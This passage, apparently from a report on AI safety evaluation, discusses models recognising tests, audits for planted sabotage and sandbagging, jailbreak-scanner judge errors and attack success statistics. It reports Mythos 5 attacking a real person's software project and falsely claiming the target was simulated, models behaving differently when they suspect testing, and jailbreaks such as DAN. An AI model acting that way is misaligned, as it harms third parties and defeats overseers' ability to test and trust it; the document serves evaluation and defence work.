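A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched the internal activity of six open models for a pattern that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt looks more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Guessing would give 0.5, and every model scored above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chats in style and subject, so the pattern may partly reflect those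 differences.

Another method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best within each of the three closed model families. This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but the model may never consider the possibility while working.

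#### Realistic simulations of unusual tasks

AISI tried to make its simulation harder to recognise by copying the tools and message format of Claude Code. This mostly worked on ordinary programming tasks. When the researchers showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. More realistic tools don't help when the task itself shows that it is a test. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because the behaviour that worries them would occur in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet.

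By late 2026, some models' recognition that they were being tested was preventing evaluators from drawing conclusions about them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of part of its results because the model was too aware of being in a simulation. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on another model's alignment for a similar reason.

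### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which Knecht and colleagues found that a model's stated recognition of a test has only a limited effect on its behaviour. A high rate of recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a finding of no misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

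In the case investigated by Järviniemi and colleagues, recognition probably did matter. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test. The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation and added evidence that the person was real to the model's notes. They also asked each model separately whether an attack would do harm.

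Six of the seven models in this experiment often went ahead with the attack even though, when asked, they said it would harm real people. With 16 pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. How much the models' answers differed from their actions depended on how the researchers phrased the question, but asking a model what is harmful does not replace watching what it does.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks. This may be an improvement, but after reading the transcripts, the researchers thought part of it might come from the model's greater awareness that someone could be testing its alignment, which generally led it not to attack.

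Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, on poor evidence, that the person was simulated. A model that correctly identifies a simulation might likewise do things there that it wouldn't do to real people, and an audit would then overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 made the same claim when its target was real.

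The best way to isolate the effect of a model's test awareness is to change only that awareness and keep the scenario the same. Testers with access to the model's internals can try to do this by suppressing the internal pattern associated with tests. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour.

If sabotage appears once the pattern is suppressed, recognition was probably preventing it. If none appears, the original finding of no sabotage is more convincing, provided the altered model still works. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions could make a model return empty answers, which a judge would also record as no sabotage. The tester should therefore also instruct the altered model to sabotage the task and confirm that it still can.

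### Whether planted misbehaviour is easier to find

The main objection to these positive controls is that a model trained on thousands of examples of one behaviour may be easier to catch than a model that developed the behaviour by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may be true of AuditBench, and cite research showing that such narrow training makes easily readable changes to a small part of a model's internal activity. Treutlein and colleagues have a similar concern about their saboteur models, which sometimes revealed their goal when the auditing agent supplied the opening words of an answer. This technique may work only on models trained the way theirs were.

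AuditBench planted the same 14 behaviours in models by different methods. Averaged across all the tools, the auditing agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviours from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. These results suggest that a detection rate depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Nobody knows what the rate would be for a model that misbehaves naturally, and it could lie outside this range.

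Planted misbehaviour can also be harder to find than misbehaviour a model develops by itself. Taylor's team directly trained its sandbagging models to underperform, so the models did not need to plan it in written reasoning that an auditor could read. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might have to reason about it in writing, which could expose it. But it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which would make it harder to catch.

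A tester could avoid some of this uncertainty by using a model that is known to misbehave without being trained to. Mythos 5 is a candidate for audits of unauthorised attacks. If an audit in a similar environment found nothing wrong with Mythos 5, finding no attacks by another model would be very weak evidence that the other model behaves well. But Mythos 5's attacks were conspicuous, and an audit that catches them could still miss a model that sabotages research by making plausible mistakes.

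## Four open-source scanners whose judges missed successful attacks

A judge that misses successful attacks makes a target look safer than it is. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreaking studies rarely measure how accurate the judge is on each target. Brokman and colleagues measured judge errors in the four scanners they compared in 2024. They labelled 1,045 responses by hand and found mistakes in all four, including a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

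### The four-scanner study

The scanners were garak (0.9.0.14.post1), Microsoft's PyRIT (0.2.2.dev0), Giskard (2.14.4) and CyberSecEval, Meta's tool for testing models that write code. The researchers used versions from the second half of 2024 and ran about 5,000 prompts against Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o.

For the labelled sample, the researchers read each attack and response, decided whether the attack had succeeded, and compared their answer with the scanner's. They left out responses with an ambiguous outcome. Judges probably do worse on those, so the error rates for a whole scan may be higher than in the sample.

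The study reports judge errors as a "margin of error" for each combination of scanner, model and type of attack.

| Scanner | Main type of judge | Lowest and highest "margin of error" |
|---|---|---|
| garak | String matching | 0.05% to 26.4% |
| PyRIT | Language model | 0.01% to 22.7% |
| Giskard | Language model, some string matching | 0.2% to 15.6% |
| CyberSecEval | Pattern matching | 10.7% to 19.8% |

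The term "margin of error" is misleading here because Brokman's team uses it for the judge's mistakes, which don't become less frequent as the scanner sends more prompts. In an opinion poll, it means the uncertainty from asking only a sample of people, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The highest value comes from garak's attempts to make Command R produce biased or offensive text. garak reported a 23% success rate on 2,852 prompts, with a "margin of error" of 26.4%. If this were like a poll's margin of error, the true rate would be between −3% and 49%. The actual sampling margin for 23% of 2,852 is about 1.5 percentage points.

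Brokman and colleagues say this worst case corresponds to the 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. If that means the judge missed 37% of the successes, its sensitivity was 63%. But elsewhere they describe the 37% as the rate at which the judge misclassified attacks, which could include false alarms. They labelled only 90 prompts for this type of garak attack, which gives 22 or 23 per model if they divided them evenly among the four models. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 59%.

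Some of the lowest values look like misprints. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks on Command R have a "margin of error" of 0.1%, but the researchers labelled only 45 such conversations, so a single mistake would give more than 2%. Values such as 0.1 and 0.2 may be fractions that should read 10% and 20%. If so, PyRIT's average margin of error over the published values would rise from about 8% to 12%, slightly worse than Giskard's 11%, and its judges may not be the most reliable of the four, despite the paper's claim that they are.

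The developers have kept updating these tools, so the 2024 error rates shouldn't be applied to current versions. garak's documentation, for example, now has a page on the quality of its detectors. But the 2026 study by Erez and colleagues also found that scores depended heavily on the judge, so anyone who uses a current version needs to measure its judges' error rates again.

### A forbidden word and a missing colon

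In one of the missed attacks, Giskard sent the target a version of the DAN jailbreak. The target took on the role and replied that it was "able and willing to make unethical content". Giskard's string-matching judge treated any response containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, presumably because models often use the word when they refuse. It therefore recorded this response as safe.

garak missed a success over a colon. Its prompt told the target to play "ANTI-DAN", a character so cautious that it refuses to explain how to bake a cake. The target replied "ANTI-DAN here!" and promised to help with the utmost caution. The judge was looking for "ANTI-DAN:", with a colon, and recorded a failed attack. The attack had worked in the sense that the target took on the role, but the response was harmless. A judge this strict could miss a harmful response in the same way, so the error matters even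 though this instance of it did no damage.

Model judges made different mistakes. In one multi-turn attack, the target gave two answers to a question about hiding one's tracks online. One was a refusal, and the other recommended a VPN, the Tor browser and cryptocurrency. The judge identified the advice but marked the attack as a failure because of "the presence of any refusal".

Giskard also raised a false alarm over a request to hack a school's computers. The target refused, but one of Giskard's models had made up a rule that responses must include a reporting mechanism for users. The refusal didn't include one, so the judge counted the attack as successful.

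### How judge errors change the reported rate

As in the invented scan of 10,000 attacks, the reported rate combines recognised successes with false alarms. If α is the true success rate, recognised successes make up sensitivity × α of all attacks. False alarms make up false-positive rate × (1 − α), because 1 − α of the attacks failed. The expected result is their sum:

reported rate = sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

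The formula assumes one attempt per goal and the same judge error rates for every response from the target.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Both systems have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The table shows the error rates these figures imply.

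| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reported rate | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more successful attacks on System A and raises more false alarms on System B. Overall accuracy combines these errors, so readers who see only the accuracy can't tell what caused the 14-point gap.

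Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the reported rate is too low when the true rate is above a threshold of false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + 1 − sensitivity), because misses then outnumber false alarms. Below the threshold, failed attacks are so common that false alarms outnumber misses, and the reported rate is too high. For a judge with 63% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is about 2.6%.

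A judge that misses 37% of successes at random can't make a very vulnerable target look safe. If half the attacks succeed, the scan will still report a success rate of about 32%. It would report a rate near zero on such a target only if the judge missed almost every success.

A judge can miss successful attacks when it doesn't recognise the kind of response an attack produces. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a string-matching judge reported a 0% success rate for one jailbreak on every model, while another judge gave rates of up to 43%, even for GPT models. The second judge may have made mistakes too, but a gap that large is a reason to read the responses.

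### Correcting the reported rate

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, he can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for System B.

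In practice, the tester has to estimate the error rates from hand-labelled examples, which adds uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to account for it. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A program then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time using a new random sample of papers and error rates drawn at random from around the measured values. The middle 95% of the results formed the 95% confidence interval.

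### When the correction fails

The correction works only if the judge flags successful attacks at a higher rate than failed ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. If the judge's sensitivity equals its false-positive rate, the formula divides by zero, and if the two are close, small errors have large effects. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 1.7 points when the difference between them is 0.6, and by 10 points when it is 0.1.

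The correction is also unreliable when the reported success rate is near zero, which is when readers most need it. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and wrongly flagged two of 100 known refusals, for a false-positive rate of 2%. If the scan reports a success rate of 1%, the corrected rate is (0.01 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about −1.3%. Lee and colleagues' method cuts the interval off at zero, but a result of zero here doesn't show that the target is safe.

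Two errors in 100 are compatible with a true false-positive rate between about 0.2% and 7%. At 0.2%, the corrected success rate would be 1%. If the judge also recognised only 10% of this attack's successes, the corrected rate would be about 8%.

The variance formula in Lee's paper multiplies the uncertainty in the false-positive rate by (1 − α)² and the uncertainty in the sensitivity by α². So when α is close to zero, labelling more failed attacks narrows the interval much more than labelling more successful ones. But the tester needs a reasonable estimate of the sensitivity first, because without one he can't tell whether α is close to zero.

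#### Error rates borrowed from another target

Measuring the judge's errors on one target and reusing them for another saves labelling time, but it can make the result less accurate. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the second target has a different share of successes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. In the two-system example, the error rates differ. Correcting System B's result with System A's error rates gives (0.60 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.73, which is further from the true rate of 0.50 than the uncorrected 0.60. The false gap between the two systems grows from 14 points to 23.

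Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found similar problems when model judges marked exam answers from two language models. He measured each judge by its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. In the worst case, correcting both models' results with the same error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In his simulations, when the judge's quality differed enough between models, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one.

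These judges graded exam answers, so the figures don't apply to safety judges. But the mathematics is the same, and safety judges also vary between targets.

Fiedler had better results with PPI++, a method that uses labelled responses from each model being tested. In its simplest form, the tester labels a random sample of the scan, calculates the sample's success rate, and adds the judge's rate on the whole scan minus its rate on the sample. Suppose people find successes in 6% of the sample, while the judge flags 3% of the sample and 2% of the whole scan. The estimate is 6% + (2% − 3%) = 5%. The full method also chooses how much weight to give the adjustment. PPI++ doesn't rely on error rates measured elsewhere, but every target needs its own labels, and a small random sample may contain very few successes.

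### Model judges in 2025 and 2026

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used safety judges on 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. The two judges' success rates differed by up to 24 points for some models and up to 25 for some attacks. One judge defines success more strictly, so its rates were consistently lower. But the gap varied so much that changing the judge could change how the models or attacks ranked.

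Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed which of two models had the higher attack success rate. A rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Beyer's team also re-examined a comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. The automated judge scored o1 as resisting 87.5% of them and Claude 78.9%, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers put the rates at 92% and 90%, a difference that is not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge raised false alarms on both models, but more often on Claude.

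#### Apologetic wording

Models usually apologise when they refuse, so a judge may learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 model judges. They copied responses to safety-related prompts and added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of each copy. The judges then had to pick the safer version or declare a tie. A tie was always the right answer, because any harmful content was still there.

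Most of the judges preferred the version with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest bias, with a net preference of 97 to 98%. Command R preferred the version without it, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

In a more realistic test, each judge compared responses from two different models, and only one model's responses had the added apology. The apology shifted a model's win rate by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by one to 13 points with the others. Judges that agreed more with human reviewers were not necessarily less sensitive to such wording. Using a panel of several judges reduced this sensitivity but did not remove it.

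All 11 judges are old models, and most scanners ask for a verdict on one response instead of a comparison between two, so we can't use the study to estimate how many successes a current scanner misses. The study suggests a useful test case, which is a response that apologises and then gives the harmful answer anyway.

#### False alarms on jailbreak responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges did only slightly better than chance on responses to jailbreaks. The researchers collected responses from four models under five attacks and had people label 6,642 of them. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench judge's accuracy on responses to unmodified harmful requests ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model.

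This is weaker evidence about judges in general than it appears. To save labour, people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They judged 1,437 of these, about 22%, to be harmful. (The paper gives 78% for this count, apparently by mistake.) The sample therefore contained many harmless responses that StrongREJECT had misclassified. It left out the obvious refusals that any judge would classify correctly, as well as every harmful response that StrongREJECT had missed.

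The study is better evidence about false alarms. Best-of-N is an attack that tries many small variations of a prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to misclassify a harmless response as a successful attack.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes, and for some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. A second model judge can help a tester choose which responses to read, but agreement between the two doesn't show that either is right.

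### Timeouts, empty replies and filter errors

An empty reply can count for or against the target, depending on the judge. A judge that searches for a marker records a failed attack because the marker is missing, while one that searches for refusal phrases finds none and records a success. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that flagged replies containing only an end-of-text token or a placeholder for an unknown word. The researchers who used it had to filter these replies out.

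A scan that counts errors as failed attacks can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 800 of 1,000 attacks time out and ten of the other 200 succeed. The success rate is 5% among the attacks that received an answer, but the scan reports 1% because it counts the timeouts as failed attacks.

Filter errors need more care because the tester has to know whose filter caused them. If the product's own filter blocked the prompt, the attack failed, and the report can attribute the failure to that filter. If the filter belongs to the service that runs the attacking model, the attack never reached the target. If it belongs to the service that runs the judge, the target responded, but the judge gave no verdict.

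When a judge returns no verdict, the attack is especially likely to have succeeded, because a service has more reason to block harmful text than a polite refusal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because submitting harmful material to them for judging often led to account suspensions. Leaving responses without a verdict out of the total could lower the success rate, so a person should read them.

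Besides the stub with no output, a tester can use stubs that return a timeout or a filter error, and check that the scanner never records either response as a pass. The successes, failures and errors in the finished report should add up to the number of attacks sent.

### How to validate a judge

The tester first needs a written definition of a successful attack. Without one, two people labelling the ANTI-DAN response could reasonably disagree, and the judge's error rate would depend on who labelled the responses.

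The next step is to insert known successes and known refusals among the ordinary responses, in the same format, so that they go through the whole scoring process. The successes should include awkward cases, such as a harmful answer that follows an apology or contains the word "unethical". The refusals should include some that repeat parts of the attack prompt. If the judge misses the inserted successes, the scan's low attack success rate is unreliable. Even if it finds them all, it may still miss kinds of success that the tester didn't think of.

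To find missed successes, someone has to read a random sample of the responses that the judge recorded as failed attacks. Suppose a scan sends 10,000 attacks and the judge flags 100 as successful. A person reads all 100 and confirms 80, which lowers the reported rate from 1% to 0.8%. He then reads a random 300 of the 9,900 apparent failures and finds six successes, or 2%. At that rate, the judge missed about 198 successes. The true attack success rate is therefore about 2.8%, and the judge's sensitivity is only about 29% (80 of 278).

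Six successes in 300 is a small sample, so the judge's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 52%. Even at the top of that range, the judge misses nearly half of the successful attacks, which the tester could not have learned from the flagged responses alone.

Human labels contain errors too. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, hired labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz, and the researchers agreed with 95% of the 90 labels they checked. When successes are rare, a few wrong labels can change the result considerably. A labeller who wrongly marks 2% of refusals as successes will add about six false successes when checking 300 apparent failures, as many as in the example. A second person should therefore check every success the first finds.

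Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. This is enough to notice a judge that constantly raises false alarms. But if only 2% of attacks succeed, 100 random responses will contain about two successes, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. The inserted successes help by providing more cases to estimate it from.

The tester should report the error rates separately for each target and attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, because an average can hide a judge's complete failure on one attack. Suppose ten attacks produce equal numbers of successes, and the judge detects 90% of the successes from nine of them but none from the tenth. Its average sensitivity is 81%, yet the scan will show no successes for the tenth attack.

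## Trying the same prompts once and fifty times

Even with a perfect judge, a scan's reported success rate depends on how many times it tries each prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next try. The one-try rate is the share of goals met when each gets a single attempt, and the at-least-once rate is the share met in at least one of K attempts. Many reports call both "attack success rate".

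### 160 unmodified prompts

Chouldechova and colleagues measured the gap between the two rates on Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. The models are old, but the statistical point applies to any target whose answers vary.

An earlier study by Chu and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat model, once each and without a jailbreak. The study's judge counted 31% as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, and higher settings give unlikely words a better chance.

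Repetition probably doesn't explain all of the increase from 31% to 83%. The two studies used different judges, although Chouldechova's team expected the judges to agree on most responses. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and users of ordinary chat products generally can't change the temperature.

The 83% also doesn't mean that the model did something harmful in response to 83% of the requests, because some of the requests weren't clearly harmful. One request labeled harmful asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy if a model complied.

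Chu and colleagues had also tested 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts per request. The best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. So repeating the plain request did about as well as the best jailbreak, though the comparison is rough because the results came from different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers who report an at-least-once rate for a new jailbreak method show that the method beats the plain request with the same number of tries.

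### How repeated tries add up

Suppose a prompt works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. In all other cases it works at least once, so:

at-least-once probability = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A prompt that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. At 10%, the chance is above 99%.

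Each prompt in a scan has its own probability p of succeeding on a single try. The one-try rate is the average of p across prompts, and the at-least-once rate over K tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K. The at-least-once rate can't be calculated from the one-try rate alone, as these three invented targets show. Each gets 100 prompts and has a one-try rate of 20%.

| How often the prompts work | One try | Ten tries | Fifty tries |
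|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 work 20% of the time | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 15 always work, 50 work 10% of the time, 35 never work | 20% | 48% | 65% |
| 20 always work, 80 never work | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Extra tries make no difference to a prompt that always works or never works. For the prompts in between, even a small chance p of working on each try can make at least one success likely over 50 tries. For a given average p, the share of prompts that work at least once is highest when every prompt has the same p.

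Changing the number of tries per prompt can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose one target has a 5% chance of obeying any prompt on each try, while another always obeys 10% of the prompts and never obeys the rest. With one try per prompt, the first target's attack success rate is half the second's. With 50 tries, if one success is enough to count, the first target's rate rises to 92% while the second's stays at 10%.

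#### A flat average on Llama 2

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in another experiment, with 100 prompts from a different collection. They tried 49 settings for how the model picks its words. Some changed the temperature, and others limited the choice to the most likely words. They collected 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. They later added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0.

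On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the one-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the at-least-once rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many prompts work less often, but moved others from almost never working to working occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the at-least-once rate rose because a prompt whose success rate goes from 0% to 2% has a 63% chance of working at least once in 49 tries.

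By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter chat model's one-try attack success rate rose more clearly with temperature.

At the other extreme, a model that always picks the most likely word should give the same answer every time, so trying a prompt 50 times is no more useful than trying it once. But the researchers sometimes got slightly different answers at this setting, possibly because they split the model across several graphics cards and used low-precision arithmetic.

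### 392 attempts against one

The method of sampling under many settings comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who called it Generation Exploitation. They compared it with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of odd-looking text to add to the prompt. On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, they reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. (The match with the 31% for Chu's plain requests is a coincidence.)

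Generation Exploitation collected more responses to each prompt than GCG did. It collected eight under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG spent 500 steps improving the text it added to the prompt, then collected a single response to the final version.

With 392 attempts, a prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. The 89% could therefore come from an attack that rarely works on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude only that we can't tell from these figures which attack is better. A fairer comparison would take 392 of the 500 versions that GCG produced along the way and count a prompt as broken if any of them worked.

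The label on a result may not show how the researchers counted. One study uses "Top-1" for the share of prompts that at least one attack breaks, while another uses it for the share that the single best attack breaks. If two attacks each break 30 of 100 prompts, with no overlap, the first definition gives 60% and the second gives 30%.

A reader who has the result of every attempt can compare two scans at the same number of tries per prompt. Suppose a prompt worked once in 50 tries. A random ten of those tries would include the success 20% of the time, so the prompt counts as 0.2 of a success when calculating the at-least-once rate for ten tries. Estimating the rate for 50 tries from only ten is much less reliable, because ten failures in a row could come from a prompt that never works or from one that works a quarter of the time. If the report gives only totals, the reader usually can't do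 either calculation.

Repeating a prompt also gives the judge more chances to wrongly flag a failed try as a success, as in the Best-of-N comparison. If a judge has a false-positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of 50 failed tries for nearly 40% of goals.

### Repeated attacks on agents

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, found a smaller effect when it repeated attacks on an agent. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests in AgentDojo of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker had five goals. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

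The average success rate across the five goals was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. About a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times, whereas practically all of them would have succeeded at least once if each had worked 57% of the time. If the attacks that always failed had no chance of working, the others must have worked about 71% of the time on a single try.

Repeating attacks raised the success rate less than writing better ones did. In the same project, CAISI and the UK's AISI wrote new attacks for this particular model, and the success rate on tasks they had set aside for testing rose from 11% to 81%. Those tasks differ from the five goals above, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.

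#### System cards that report several attempts

Some AI developers now give results by number of attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

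VentureBeat reports attack success rates for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as an agent operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards, they still succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

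Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a comparison of newer models on indirect prompt injection. Opus 5's attack success rate was 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts.

The last column of the table shows what the formula would predict if every goal were equally easy.

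| Target | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if all goals were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AgentDojo | 57% | 80% within 25 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
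| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Every measured rate is lower than the prediction, as expected when some goals are harder than others. The gap is small for a few attempts and large for many. Applying the formula to a one-try rate alone therefore gives roughly an upper limit, which can be far too high.

Even that limit holds only if the attacker learns nothing between attempts. An attacker who studies each refusal and improves the next prompt could do better than the formula predicts. Attackers could also do worse in practice than in a test, because a company may notice 200 malicious emails and block the sender. CAISI recommends testing with repeated attempts for applications where attackers can try repeatedly, particularly when trying again is easy.

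VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found results by number of attempts only in Anthropic's document for Opus 4.8. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, which a buyer can't compare with a rate for 100 attempts. Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

### What zero successes allow

If none of n attempts succeeds, the best guess for the success rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. To find out how much higher, suppose it is p. All n independent attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely this becomes, and the usual cut-off is the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

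(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a scan of the same size would find at least one success more than 95% of the time.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is easy to work out in one's head. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

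| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The bound holds only if the tester drew the scan's attacks at random from the attacks the reader cares about, which is rarely true. Three hundred failures of old public jailbreaks give a bound of 1% for that kind of attack, but they give little evidence about an attack that someone invents next month.

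A scan that tries each prompt once only bounds the success rate for a single try. Suppose a scan sends 300 different prompts once each and all of them fail. The one-try success rate could still be 1%. If each prompt had a 1% chance of succeeding on every try, an attacker who tried each one 50 times would succeed with nearly 40% of them. To bound the share of prompts that succeed at least once in 50 tries, the tester has to try each prompt 50 times.

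#### Allowing for the judge

If the judge misses some successes, the upper bound on the attack success rate has to be raised. When the judge recognises a share S of successes, the rate of recognised successes is S times the true rate, so the tester has to divide the bound by S. In the study of four open-source scanners, the worst error rate implies a sensitivity (S) of 0.63 if it refers only to missed successes. At that sensitivity, zero recognised successes in 300 attempts gives an upper bound of 1% / 0.63, or about 1.6%. False alarms don't affect this result because they can only add to the count, which was zero.

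The same formula can give a lower limit for the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the tester inserts 50 known successes and the judge misses none. The judge's miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, which puts the lower limit for its sensitivity at about 94%. This limit applies only to successes like the inserted ones.

Dividing 1% by 0.94 gives about 1.1%, but this figure relies on two bounds, each with up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the tester can allow 2.5% for each bound by replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in both formulas. The bound on the attack success rate is then about 1.3%.

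### Why ten tries on 30 prompts are not 300 trials

The formula for zero successes applies to independent attempts. Ten tries of the same prompt aren't independent in the sense the formula requires, because they share whatever makes that prompt strong or weak. If the target reliably refuses a prompt, the second refusal adds little information, and the tenth adds almost none.

Suppose a scan tries 30 prompts ten times each and all 300 tries fail. Treating these as 300 independent trials gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate per try. The safe approach is to count prompts instead. None of the 30 worked in ten tries, which gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of similar prompts that would work at least once in ten tries. The success rate per try can't be higher than that share, so 9.5% is a safe bound for it too.

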